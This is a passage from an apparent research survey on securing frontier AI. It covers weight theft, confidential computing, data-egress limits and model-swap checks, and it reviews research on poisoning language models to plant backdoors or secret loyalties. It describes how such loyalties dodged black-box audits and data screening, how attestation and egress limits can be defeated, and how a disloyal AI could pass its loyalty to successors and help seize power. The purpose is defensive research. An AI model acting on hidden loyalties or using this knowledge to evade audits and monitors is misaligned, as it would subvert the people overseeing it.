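The two lists together name eight companies, and their overlap suggests that they missed hardly any. This estimate of the number missed is probably too low, because the lists are not independent. When one source passes names to another, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks, even if many copiers remain undiscovered. The advisory also covers only companies based in China, and all seven in Anthropic's report are Chinese, so the estimate could not reveal copiers in other countries.

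For poisoning and weight theft, there aren't even two lists to compare. Distillation leaves records on the provider's servers because every request passes through them. But someone who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place, and a working backdoor can go unnoticed. The scarcity of reports about these attacks could mean that they are rare, or that they are common and usually succeed.

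## Threat analyses and prototypes for protecting model weights

Engineers who protect model weights have few confirmed thefts to learn from, so they list the ways someone could reach the weights, judge which attackers could use each one, and work out what would block it.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the best-known threat analysis for model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 methods of attack in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting an outdated program or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others involve bribery, burglary or a dishonest supplier. The list also includes model extraction and distillation, because the analysis covers imitating a model as well as stealing its files.

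Most of the routes come from real attacks on other kinds of computer system. The researchers included a route without a public example only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several said they knew of secret cases. The list is fairly solid because evidence that a method such as bribery works doesn't have to come from the theft of a frontier model.

The researchers then divided attackers into five groups by their resources. With the experts' help, they scored each group's chance of succeeding by each route in a single operation, from 1 to 5. A protection generally belongs at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the route it blocks. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weakest groups but higher for state hackers, so a company concerned only about criminals can ignore them.

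| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added protections | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, two-person approval of sensitive code | 2 |
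| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or a sealed device | 8 |

A company needs to protect every route a thief could use to steal a model's weights. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If the company completely blocks only one route, the chance falls to 34 per cent.

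The real scores can't be used for a calculation like this because they are rough summaries of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. They also assume a target with SL1 defences, so they don't show how likely a state would be to steal weights from a company that had reached SL3.

Experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 protections would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. The definition of SL5 reflects this doubt, as it requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would work. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

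### Where the companies stand

RAND did not design the levels as a certification scheme, so there is no official SL3 or SL4 rating. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments to protect weights across 12 companies' policies, but the companies may define their goals differently.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced protections for Claude Opus 4 that were meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. This is close to SL3, except that Anthropic excluded the most sophisticated insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment, judges security at frontier AI companies to be roughly equivalent to SL3. If so, these companies are not ready to defend against the states that would have the most reason to steal a leading model.

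The techniques that make models better are also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to these techniques and lists 44 routes to them. Someone can give away a technique in a short conversation, so measures that rely on weight files being very large don't protect it.

### Confidential computing

A company can encrypt stored weights, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them. At that moment, an intruder who controls the machine could normally copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. If Wren ran in a rented data centre, it would work like this:

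1. Wren's makers encrypt the weights and keep the decryption key on a separate key server.
2. A machine in the data centre starts an isolated environment. The processor encrypts that environment's memory, so the operating system and the cloud company's staff can't read it. As Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains, the graphics processor needs protection too, because the weights pass through its memory.
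3. The hardware produces a report that identifies the software in the environment, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. A checking service compares the report with a list of approved software.
5. If they match, the key server sends the decryption key into the protected memory, and Wren can start.

The last three steps follow the procedure in NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*. Someone who steals the disks gets only encrypted files. If an intruder alters the software, the report changes and the intruder doesn't receive the key.

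The report proves which software is running, but not that it is safe. If someone approves a program that leaks weights, the key server will accept it. Anthropic acknowledges that the decision ultimately rests with the key server, and is exploring arrangements in which other organisations check the code and run their own key servers. That would make it harder for one corrupt employee to approve a bad program.

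Protection may require little extra computing power. In a benchmark by NVIDIA, which sells the processors, protected processors answered queries at up to 98 per cent of normal speed. That is the best result, and it applies to using a model, not training one. The protection described there links at most eight graphics processors, while a large training run uses thousands.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) says that NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors rely partly on protections in the machine's main processor, so a flaw there could expose them too. It adds that commercial products don't claim to resist physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published one such attack, called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they recovered secret keys that sign the hardware's reports, which could let an attacker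 make an unsafe machine look safe.

Operations that are harmless on their own can also add up to a theft. RAND gives the example of a program that reads a single weight. Running it once reveals almost nothing, but repeating it for every weight copies the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip accept operations only in an approved order, or combining them into larger blocks that engineers have checked for leaks. They list as an open question whether either approach is feasible for ordinary AI work.

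Finally, companies use many kinds of chip, and a thief would presumably choose the least protected copy of a model. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and that Anthropic runs its models on TPUs as well as on Amazon and NVIDIA chips.

### Limits on outgoing data

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that weights may be easier to protect than most secrets because the files are so big. If data can leave the building only slowly, a thief needs a very long time to get the files out.

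Wren has 520 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 1.04 terabytes. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying them would take about 14 minutes. One of RAND's examples limits outgoing data to 400 kilobytes an hour:

1.04 trillion bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per hour = 2.6 million hours, or about 297 years

The thief could finish sooner by compressing the weights. Models still work fairly well with half a byte per weight, which would reduce the file to 260 gigabytes and the time to about 74 years. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, and preferably smaller still.

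An exception suggested in the same passage could easily weaken the limit. Each approved researcher could receive a gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A hacker who controlled all 50 could remove the compressed copy of Wren in just over five months. Even one account, at 12 gigabytes a year, would exceed the report's suggested annual total of 1 per cent of the model's size, which for Wren is 10.4 gigabytes.

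Limits are harder to apply to a model that serves the public. For SL4, RAND suggests that the hardware should limit output to about 5 per cent of the model's size per year. For Wren, that is 52 gigabytes, or 142 megabytes a day. If each customer receives 2,000 words a day, or about 12 kilobytes, the allowance covers only about 12,000 customers. The company could run more copies, each with its own allowance, but a thief who had broken into ten of them could take a different part of the compressed file from each and have all of it in six months instead of five years.

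This helps to explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about the idea. Some considered it extremely useful and almost no burden, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different uses. A company that keeps its strongest model for internal research may need to send out very little data, while a popular chatbot has to send out a great deal.

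Thiergart and colleagues consider the first case. They suggest sending out final answers without the reasoning, or having the protected model write plans for weaker models outside to carry out. They acknowledge that the method fails if a model isn't much larger than the output people need from it.

Companies have started to use such limits. In 2025, Anthropic announced early controls on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. In its account of confidential computing, it says it may add another limit on servers that hold decrypted weights.

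### Checking that the deployed model is the tested one

A saboteur only has to get something into a system and doesn't face the thief's problem of getting a huge file out. RAND left sabotage of models outside the scope of its security levels. In a 2026 essay, *Why Securing AI Model Weights Isn't Enough*, Banerjee argues that no comparable framework exists for integrity and that people underrate this gap.

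One of Banerjee's examples is the model swap, in which an attacker with access to the servers that run a model replaces the tested weights with a poisoned version. Careful handling of the training data would not prevent this. Banerjee recommends signed records of how the company made the model and regular checks of the running weights against a reference hash.

For Wren, the testers would compute a hash of the file they tested and sign it with their results. The program that loads the weights would hash them again and not start if the hashes differed. Confidential computing could strengthen this, because the hardware's report would show that the machine was running a loading program that makes the check. The company would also need to repeat the check, since an intruder might alter the weights in memory after loading.

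Companies often compress a model after training to make it cheaper to run. Compression changes the model's hash even if nobody has tampered with it. The company would have to test the compressed version, or keep a signed record of the conversion that is detailed enough for somebody else to repeat it. The settings and instructions that accompany the weights need the same treatment.

A customer who sees only Wren's answers can't compute its hash. They could save its answers to some test questions and compare them with later answers to the same questions, but this would probably miss a swapped model that behaves differently only when it receives a rare trigger. They need either the hardware's signed report or an inspector they trust.

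Banerjee also suggests a way to check whether the tested model was clean in the first place, for companies that can prove nobody has altered their training data since they used it. They could run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. Processing text takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, so this would be very expensive but not absurd for a model that a government depends on.

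The check would work only if the trigger appeared in the data and the company knew what misbehaviour to look for. Banerjee describes experiments in which models learned triggers that never appeared in their training examples, so a clever attacker may be able to keep the trigger out of the data.

Evidence of real attacks of this kind is less developed than the theory. In the essay, Banerjee says that a security researcher's public posts accidentally gave Grok 4 a backdoor, and that there is no evidence the researcher deliberately poisoned public code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, say that the same researcher did deliberately poison public code that DeepSeek used to train R1. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so neither case is strong evidence without more detail.

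### Prototypes

The most ambitious project is the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, which began in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies that follow current best practice fall short of SL5, and will probably still fall short when AI can automate AI research.

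In March 2026 the task force published a first draft of its standard, written by Thiergart and colleagues. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The design puts AI development on a network with no outside connections. Within it, the strongest models sit in "weight enclaves", where only signed programs can run and hardware limits how much data can leave. Anyone who needs to move more than that must carry it out on an encrypted disk.

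The draft also covers integrity. It treats poisoned training data as a kind of malicious software and calls for isolating outside data until it has passed automatic checks and human review. People could review only a tiny part of a dataset the size of Wren's, since reading 11 trillion tokens once at 250 words a minute would take about 275,000 working years. Nearly all the data would therefore have to be screened by automatic checks alone, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing check is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

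The draft shouldn't count as independent support for RAND's levels, because at least three of the people named in its acknowledgments, including Anthropic's deputy head of security, also advised RAND. One advantage of the draft is that people who would have to apply the standard helped to write it.

According to a project description on the website of MATS, a research training programme, the task force will build a prototype SL5 data centre with leading AI companies this year. Trainees would test its physical security and its isolation from outside networks. The task force does not appear to have published any results from the prototype, so the design as a whole remains largely untested.

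MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a smaller project with a more concrete result. In this pilot, an outside evaluator, AVERI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure environment. The aim was to keep the model secret from the evaluator and the test questions secret from Google, as the Singapore report had proposed.

The main difficulty was that AVERI had to approve code it wasn't allowed to read. Software from OpenMined, which makes tools for private collaboration, divided the code into small pieces and let the hidden pieces use only approved functions that had no access to the network. Nothing could run until both sides agreed. But rebuilding the model entirely from openly available parts was too much work, so some of Google's private code remained and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". The pilot is good evidence that two parties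 who don't fully trust each other can run such a test, but weaker evidence that the questions were secret from a determined developer.

### Cost and access

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage describes a common objection that protecting AI systems from the best state hackers is impossible or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage finds this view reasonable but thinks the effort is sometimes justified, especially for model weights.

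Protecting model weights takes much more than equipment. RAND's SL4 requires a security team of about 100 people with the power to overrule product managers. Following the SL5 draft might prevent a company from training one model across several sites, because too little data could pass between enclaves. A company that accepted this limit while its rivals did not could fall behind. Specialists in the 2025 survey were undecided on average about how much $10 million would achieve for weight security, which is understandable if the main burden is slower research.

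Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of what secure use of a model would cost. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that government and industry run a small pilot to measure it. The pilot would be a better first step than the national programme to reach SL5 proposed in Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, since its results would show whether the larger programme was worth paying for. However, new chips and buildings take years, so a company that waits for the results may start too late.

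Some of this work can only be done inside large companies, because outsiders can't measure how much data a company's researchers need to take out or see which rules they ignore when a deadline is near. But TEE.fail, an academic paper, revealed a serious weakness using cheap equipment. A university could also put a large downloadable model behind a limited connection, hire people to try to steal or replace it, and publish the results. Companies could make such tests more realistic by releasing daily totals of the data that leaves their protected systems, which would reveal little about their models.

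## Using present models to study attacks on more capable ones

Research on poisoning has a timing problem like that of secure hardware, because the models a saboteur would most want to corrupt don't exist yet. Researchers can only experiment on present models and try to work out which results will still hold for later ones.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) sets out a programme for using present models to study attacks on more capable ones. Forethought published it as a rough note and warned that it had less confidence than usual in the conclusions.

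### Hidden loyalties

Forethought worries that poisoning could give a future model a hidden loyalty, meaning that the model secretly works for one person or group. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) describes such loyalties along two dimensions: how many situations trigger the behaviour, and how freely the model chooses what to do. An ordinary backdoor is narrow on both dimensions because its trigger and response are fixed. At the other extreme, a model would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own methods. The agenda leaves open whether anyone could build such a model today.

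A disloyal chatbot could do a lot of damage, but its developer would eventually replace it. Forethought thinks the danger becomes catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. A model that did most of the work of building its successor could tamper with that work and pass its loyalty on, and the successor could do the same. In the end, all of a company's most capable systems might serve one person and help that person seize power. Forethought's earlier report, *AI-enabled coups* (2025), describes a scenario in which loyalties spread this way until disloyal systems are working inside institutions such as the military.

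In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee argues that such a catastrophe requires three conditions at once: the attacker can instil the intended loyalty, the model can hide it, and the model is capable enough, and in the right position, to act on it. Banerjee thinks the first condition has been met or nearly met, is least sure about the second, and expects automated AI research to satisfy the third before superhuman persuasion or control of robots does. Banerjee discussed the essay with Tom Davidson, who wrote the January note, so it is not independent support for Forethought's date.

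The likely attackers have inside access. Forethought lists foreign hackers, employees, misaligned AI systems and combinations of these. An outsider who can only publish web pages is less likely. *Secretly loyal AIs* (2025) predicts that poisoned pretraining data would produce only basic backdoors, because the attacker would see very little of the training process.

### Three reasons to start early

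Forethought considers developing defences the most important reason to study attacks on present models. Good defences take many rounds of failure and repair, and a company that waits until it has an expert-level AI researcher may not have time for them.

Early tests can also help researchers forecast when an attack will become feasible. Forethought guessed in January that audits using only queries could probably catch a hidden loyalty in a present model. By May, Lamerton and Roger had tested something close to this in a modest experiment, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name failed in all 450 attempts on each model. When they knew the name, direct questioning worked in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts. The guess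 was too optimistic, at least for narrow loyalties.

The third reason is that some security measures need a long lead time. If experiments show that defenders win only when they have a complete record of the training data, companies should start building the recording system years before they need it, because nobody can make a tamper-proof record of a training run after it has happened. If experiments show that attackers win mainly because they know how the audits work, companies should instead limit who knows the details, which they can do quickly.

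### Three levels of company security

Forethought divides the research by how well the company protects itself:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops anyone from secretly replacing a deployed model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audits the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |
| Suggested share of additional research | 40% | 55% | 5% |

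Forethought suspects that leading companies are at plan C, where an attacker can swap the model without needing to poison any data. Better machine learning can't fix that, so Forethought gives plan C only 5 per cent, mostly for demonstrations that might persuade companies to improve their security.

Forethought thinks plan A is more likely than not to be in place when the danger arrives, because AI will by then have made the engineering easier. But attacks are more likely to succeed under plan B, and companies will probably have to rely on it if very capable AI arrives within a few years. The less likely plan can therefore deserve more work. Suppose plan A is twice as likely as plan B, but an attack is three times as likely to succeed under plan B. If research could remove the same fraction of the risk in each case, plan B would deserve 1.5 times as much effort as plan A. Forethought gives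 plan B about 1.4 times as much, although it presents this split as a judgement and doesn't derive it from figures like these.

The case for plan B may be stronger than the split suggests, because much of the research on it would also help a company at plan A. An audit that works without a record of the training data will also work with one. Research on plan A often wouldn't help a company at plan B, because a filter for recorded data is useless to a company that can't be sure it has recorded everything.

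### Rounds of attack and defence

For plans A and B, Forethought proposes a repeated contest between a red team and a blue team:

1. The organisers imitate a company's training process on a small scale and give the blue team the protections of the chosen plan.
2. The blue team sets up the best filters and audits in current use, and then leaves them unchanged.
3. The red team tries to get a harmful model past them. If it fails, the organisers give it more access or information until it succeeds.
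4. The red team's method now stays fixed while the blue team looks for a better defence.
5. If the blue team finds one that works reliably, the contest returns to step 3. If not, the organisers give the blue team extra protections until it can win.

Changing one side at a time shows which change made the difference. Step 5 also identifies the cheapest extra security that would let the defender win, which companies need to know for planning.

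The main risk is that the blue team finds a defence that works against only one attack. TrojAI's detectors often did poorly on models from another round, and the same could happen here. Forethought wants defences that also work on new attacks, so the organisers should test each defence that seems to work with a new red team whose methods the blue team has never seen.

### Trends across model sizes

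A researcher can put the same harmless fault into models of several sizes, measure the effect and extend the trend to larger models. The forecast will be right only if they follow the same curve and developers train them in a similar way.

Changes in training can break even a well-established trend. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes how pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The loss does not capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. A trend in backdoors measured straight after pretraining could fail for the same reason. Hu and colleagues found that their clear increase with model size appeared only after post-training began.

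Three model sizes can't establish the shape of a curve. Suppose that a backdoor works in 20, 30 and 40 per cent of tests on models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights. Let x be 0, 1 and 2 for these models, so that it rises by one whenever the size increases tenfold. A straight line fits perfectly, but so does every curve of the form

success (%) = 20 + 10x + c × x(x − 1)(x − 2)

The last term is zero at all three tested sizes, whatever the value of c. For a model with 1,000 billion weights, x is 3 and the forecast is 50 + 6c, which is 80 per cent if c = 5 and 20 per cent if c = −5. Between the tested sizes, the curves for both values of c stay within 2 percentage points of the straight line, so testing a few more models in that range would hardly help, and the researcher needs to test a larger one.

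Measurement error makes the forecast even less certain. The hidden loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models appeared in 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 per cent of 200 test conversations at the three sizes they tested. Although these rates barely vary with size, sampling error alone would give a forecast range of about 57 to 83 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence) for a model of Wren's size, 520 billion weights, even if the true relationship were a straight line on this scale. That range doesn't allow for differences between training runs, which can be large.

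Researchers could make such forecasts more trustworthy by publishing a prediction for the next larger model before training it. Several correct predictions in a row would be much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

### Small models with a known fault

Many researchers study "model organisms", models they have deliberately given a fault. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes the approach as starting with artificial cases and gradually moving to more realistic ones, in which researchers do less to cause the bad behaviour.

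A result from such a model carries over if the fault would work similarly in a stronger model, and if the defence detects the fault rather than a side effect of how the researchers planted it. Even within one model, a study of simple backdoors would have been a poor guide to hidden loyalties. When Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor into the 7-billion-weight model, it worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The hidden loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations and still appeared only about 70 per cent of the time.

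How often the loyalty appeared also depended on the test. An AI auditor that knew exactly what to look for audited each of the three models 20 times, and the loyalty appeared in only 40 to 50 per cent of each model's audits.

Lamerton and Roger's test of data screening shows how a result can depend on the amount of poison. They had an AI monitor rate 100 random training conversations. When about 3 per cent of the data was poisoned, one of the three conversations rated most suspicious was poisoned. The other two were false alarms, from about 97 clean conversations. In the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, only 0.00016 per cent of the documents were poisoned. At that share, the same false alarm rate would produce roughly 13,000 false alarms for every poisoned document. Two false alarms are too few for a precise estimate, but a monitor that looks useful for a small post-training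 dataset could clearly be hopeless for pretraining data.

A defence's failures on a weaker model probably carry over to a stronger one better than its successes do. If an audit misses a fault in a small model with little ability to hide it, there is little reason to trust the audit on a stronger model. Even if the audit finds the fault, it may fail on a stronger model that is better at hiding faults.

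### Rehearsals

A company can also test its staff and procedures by planting harmless flaws. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose inserting these flaws into the work of a company's AI agents and measuring how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but no company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

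A rehearsal seems worthwhile because it could measure the chance that a flagged attack reaches a human reviewer. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at about 50. If those 50 were chosen at random, a real attack among the flagged transcripts would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being reviewed. AI filters choose them, so the true chance is presumably higher. Rehearsals can also reveal delays. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

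These results depend less than laboratory results on how future models work. But they hold only if the number of reviewers and their workload and tools stay similar, and if the planted flaws are about as hard to spot as real ones. The workload is already changing quickly as companies run more agents. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

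Companies could also rehearse recovering from data poisoning. A security team might add a few harmless marked documents to a dataset, then ask engineers to list every model trained on them and restore a version from before the change. Engineers who couldn't do this would have little chance with real poison, which is harder to find because it isn't marked.

### Objections to early study

Experiments on present models can give researchers practice at building and breaking defences, even if a small chatbot is very unlike a model as capable as an expert AI researcher. But this doesn't justify trusting the experiments' numbers for much stronger models. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* treats existing backdoor research as a natural starting point but argues that hidden loyalties have properties that set them apart.

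Defences could also become outdated before anyone needs them. A detector that analyses weights may stop working when developers change how they build or train models. Access controls, signatures and data records should last longer. Chaver similarly favours infrastructure security because it depends less than interpretability research on how an AI system works internally. An early programme can reduce this risk by funding records and test procedures as well as detectors.

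The hardest practical question is what to publish. Other teams need shared test models to compare defences, and a public demonstration may persuade a company to invest in security. But a detailed method for planting a secret loyalty in a model could help an insider who has access to a training system but lacks the expertise to misuse it. A researcher who co-wrote *A research agenda for secret loyalties* responded to this concern in an online comment, arguing that defences should be mature before real attacks occur and that they knew no better way to achieve this than artificial stress tests. They suggested building the models and publishing what researchers learn from them, but not how to make them.

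This compromise makes results harder to judge, because detection rates depend heavily on how researchers plant a fault, as *AuditBench* showed, and readers who don't know the method can't tell how far to trust them. Describing defences is also risky, because an attacker who knows exactly how an audit works can practise against it. One solution would be for an outside body to organise tests on hidden models, as in TrojAI. It could share the planting methods with a few outside reviewers and publish the error rates. Security research already has too few defence papers, so a rule that discouraged all publication would probably do more harm than good.

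A broader objection is that a superintelligent AI would get around any security measure, so only making AI trustworthy can help. Chaver considers this view reasonable, and Banerjee concedes that such an AI might defeat any monitoring. But in Forethought's scenario, AI acquires the loyalty earlier, when it is about as good as human experts. Security that works at that stage could prevent the disloyal superintelligence from being built.

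Banerjee also argues that hidden loyalties are easier to fight than accidental misalignment. Companies can monitor what employees ask their AI researchers to do, and models from different companies can check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to corrupt them all. But monitoring employees' requests could miss a loyalty that a misaligned AI system plants on its own. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would leave no comparable models to check its own.

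Another claimed advantage is that auditors can list the people a model might serve. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates, or up to 2,000 with all relevant insiders. But auditors must also guess what triggers the loyalty. With 100 possible triggers and 20 audits for each combination, 25 candidates would require 50,000 audits and 2,000 candidates would require 4 million. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive unless auditors can narrow the possibilities first. Auditors would also need untampered models for comparison, since the smallest untampered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits when the auditor knew what to look for.

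### How much time remains

Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general request while people supervised, corrected and approved it. No part that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. At OpenAI, agents did 5.7 workdays for every human workday in November, although this figure measures the amount of work and not its value.

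Two points are even weaker evidence of a trend than three. Claude's share would reach 100 per cent in early 2028 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month. Had it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have reached 100 per cent by mid-November 2026, but it did not, since people still set the main research directions.

Better evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. METR's estimate of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the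 tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR agreed in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though bottlenecks or errors in the estimates could mean it takes longer. Pistillo and colleagues say the companies themselves expect to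 hand over all of their AI research to AI between 2027 and 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this outcome as possible but not inevitable.

Researchers can sensibly plan on one to two more years for early study, though there is a serious chance they will have less. A slowdown would give them longer. But Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown during the period METR was studying, so it would be unwise to count on one.

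AI already has much of the access that Forethought's scenario requires. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents at leading companies generate and filter training data and help score the answers of models in training. A model with a hidden loyalty would therefore have ways to influence its successor even before it matched human experts, though it might not yet be skilled enough to do so without being caught.

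The short schedule strengthens the case for plan B, which Forethought called urgent if very capable AI was only a few years away. It also favours work that produces results quickly. A company could hold its first rehearsal within weeks and begin recording its training data with the next run. A contest as long as TrojAI, which took about six years from start to final report, would finish far too late.

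AI could speed up the defenders' work as well, since models are improving fastest on well-defined tasks, such as contests with clear scores. But if a company uses its own model to search for hidden loyalties, that model might have one itself. It would be safer to give at least part of the job to another developer's model and have people check a sample of the results.
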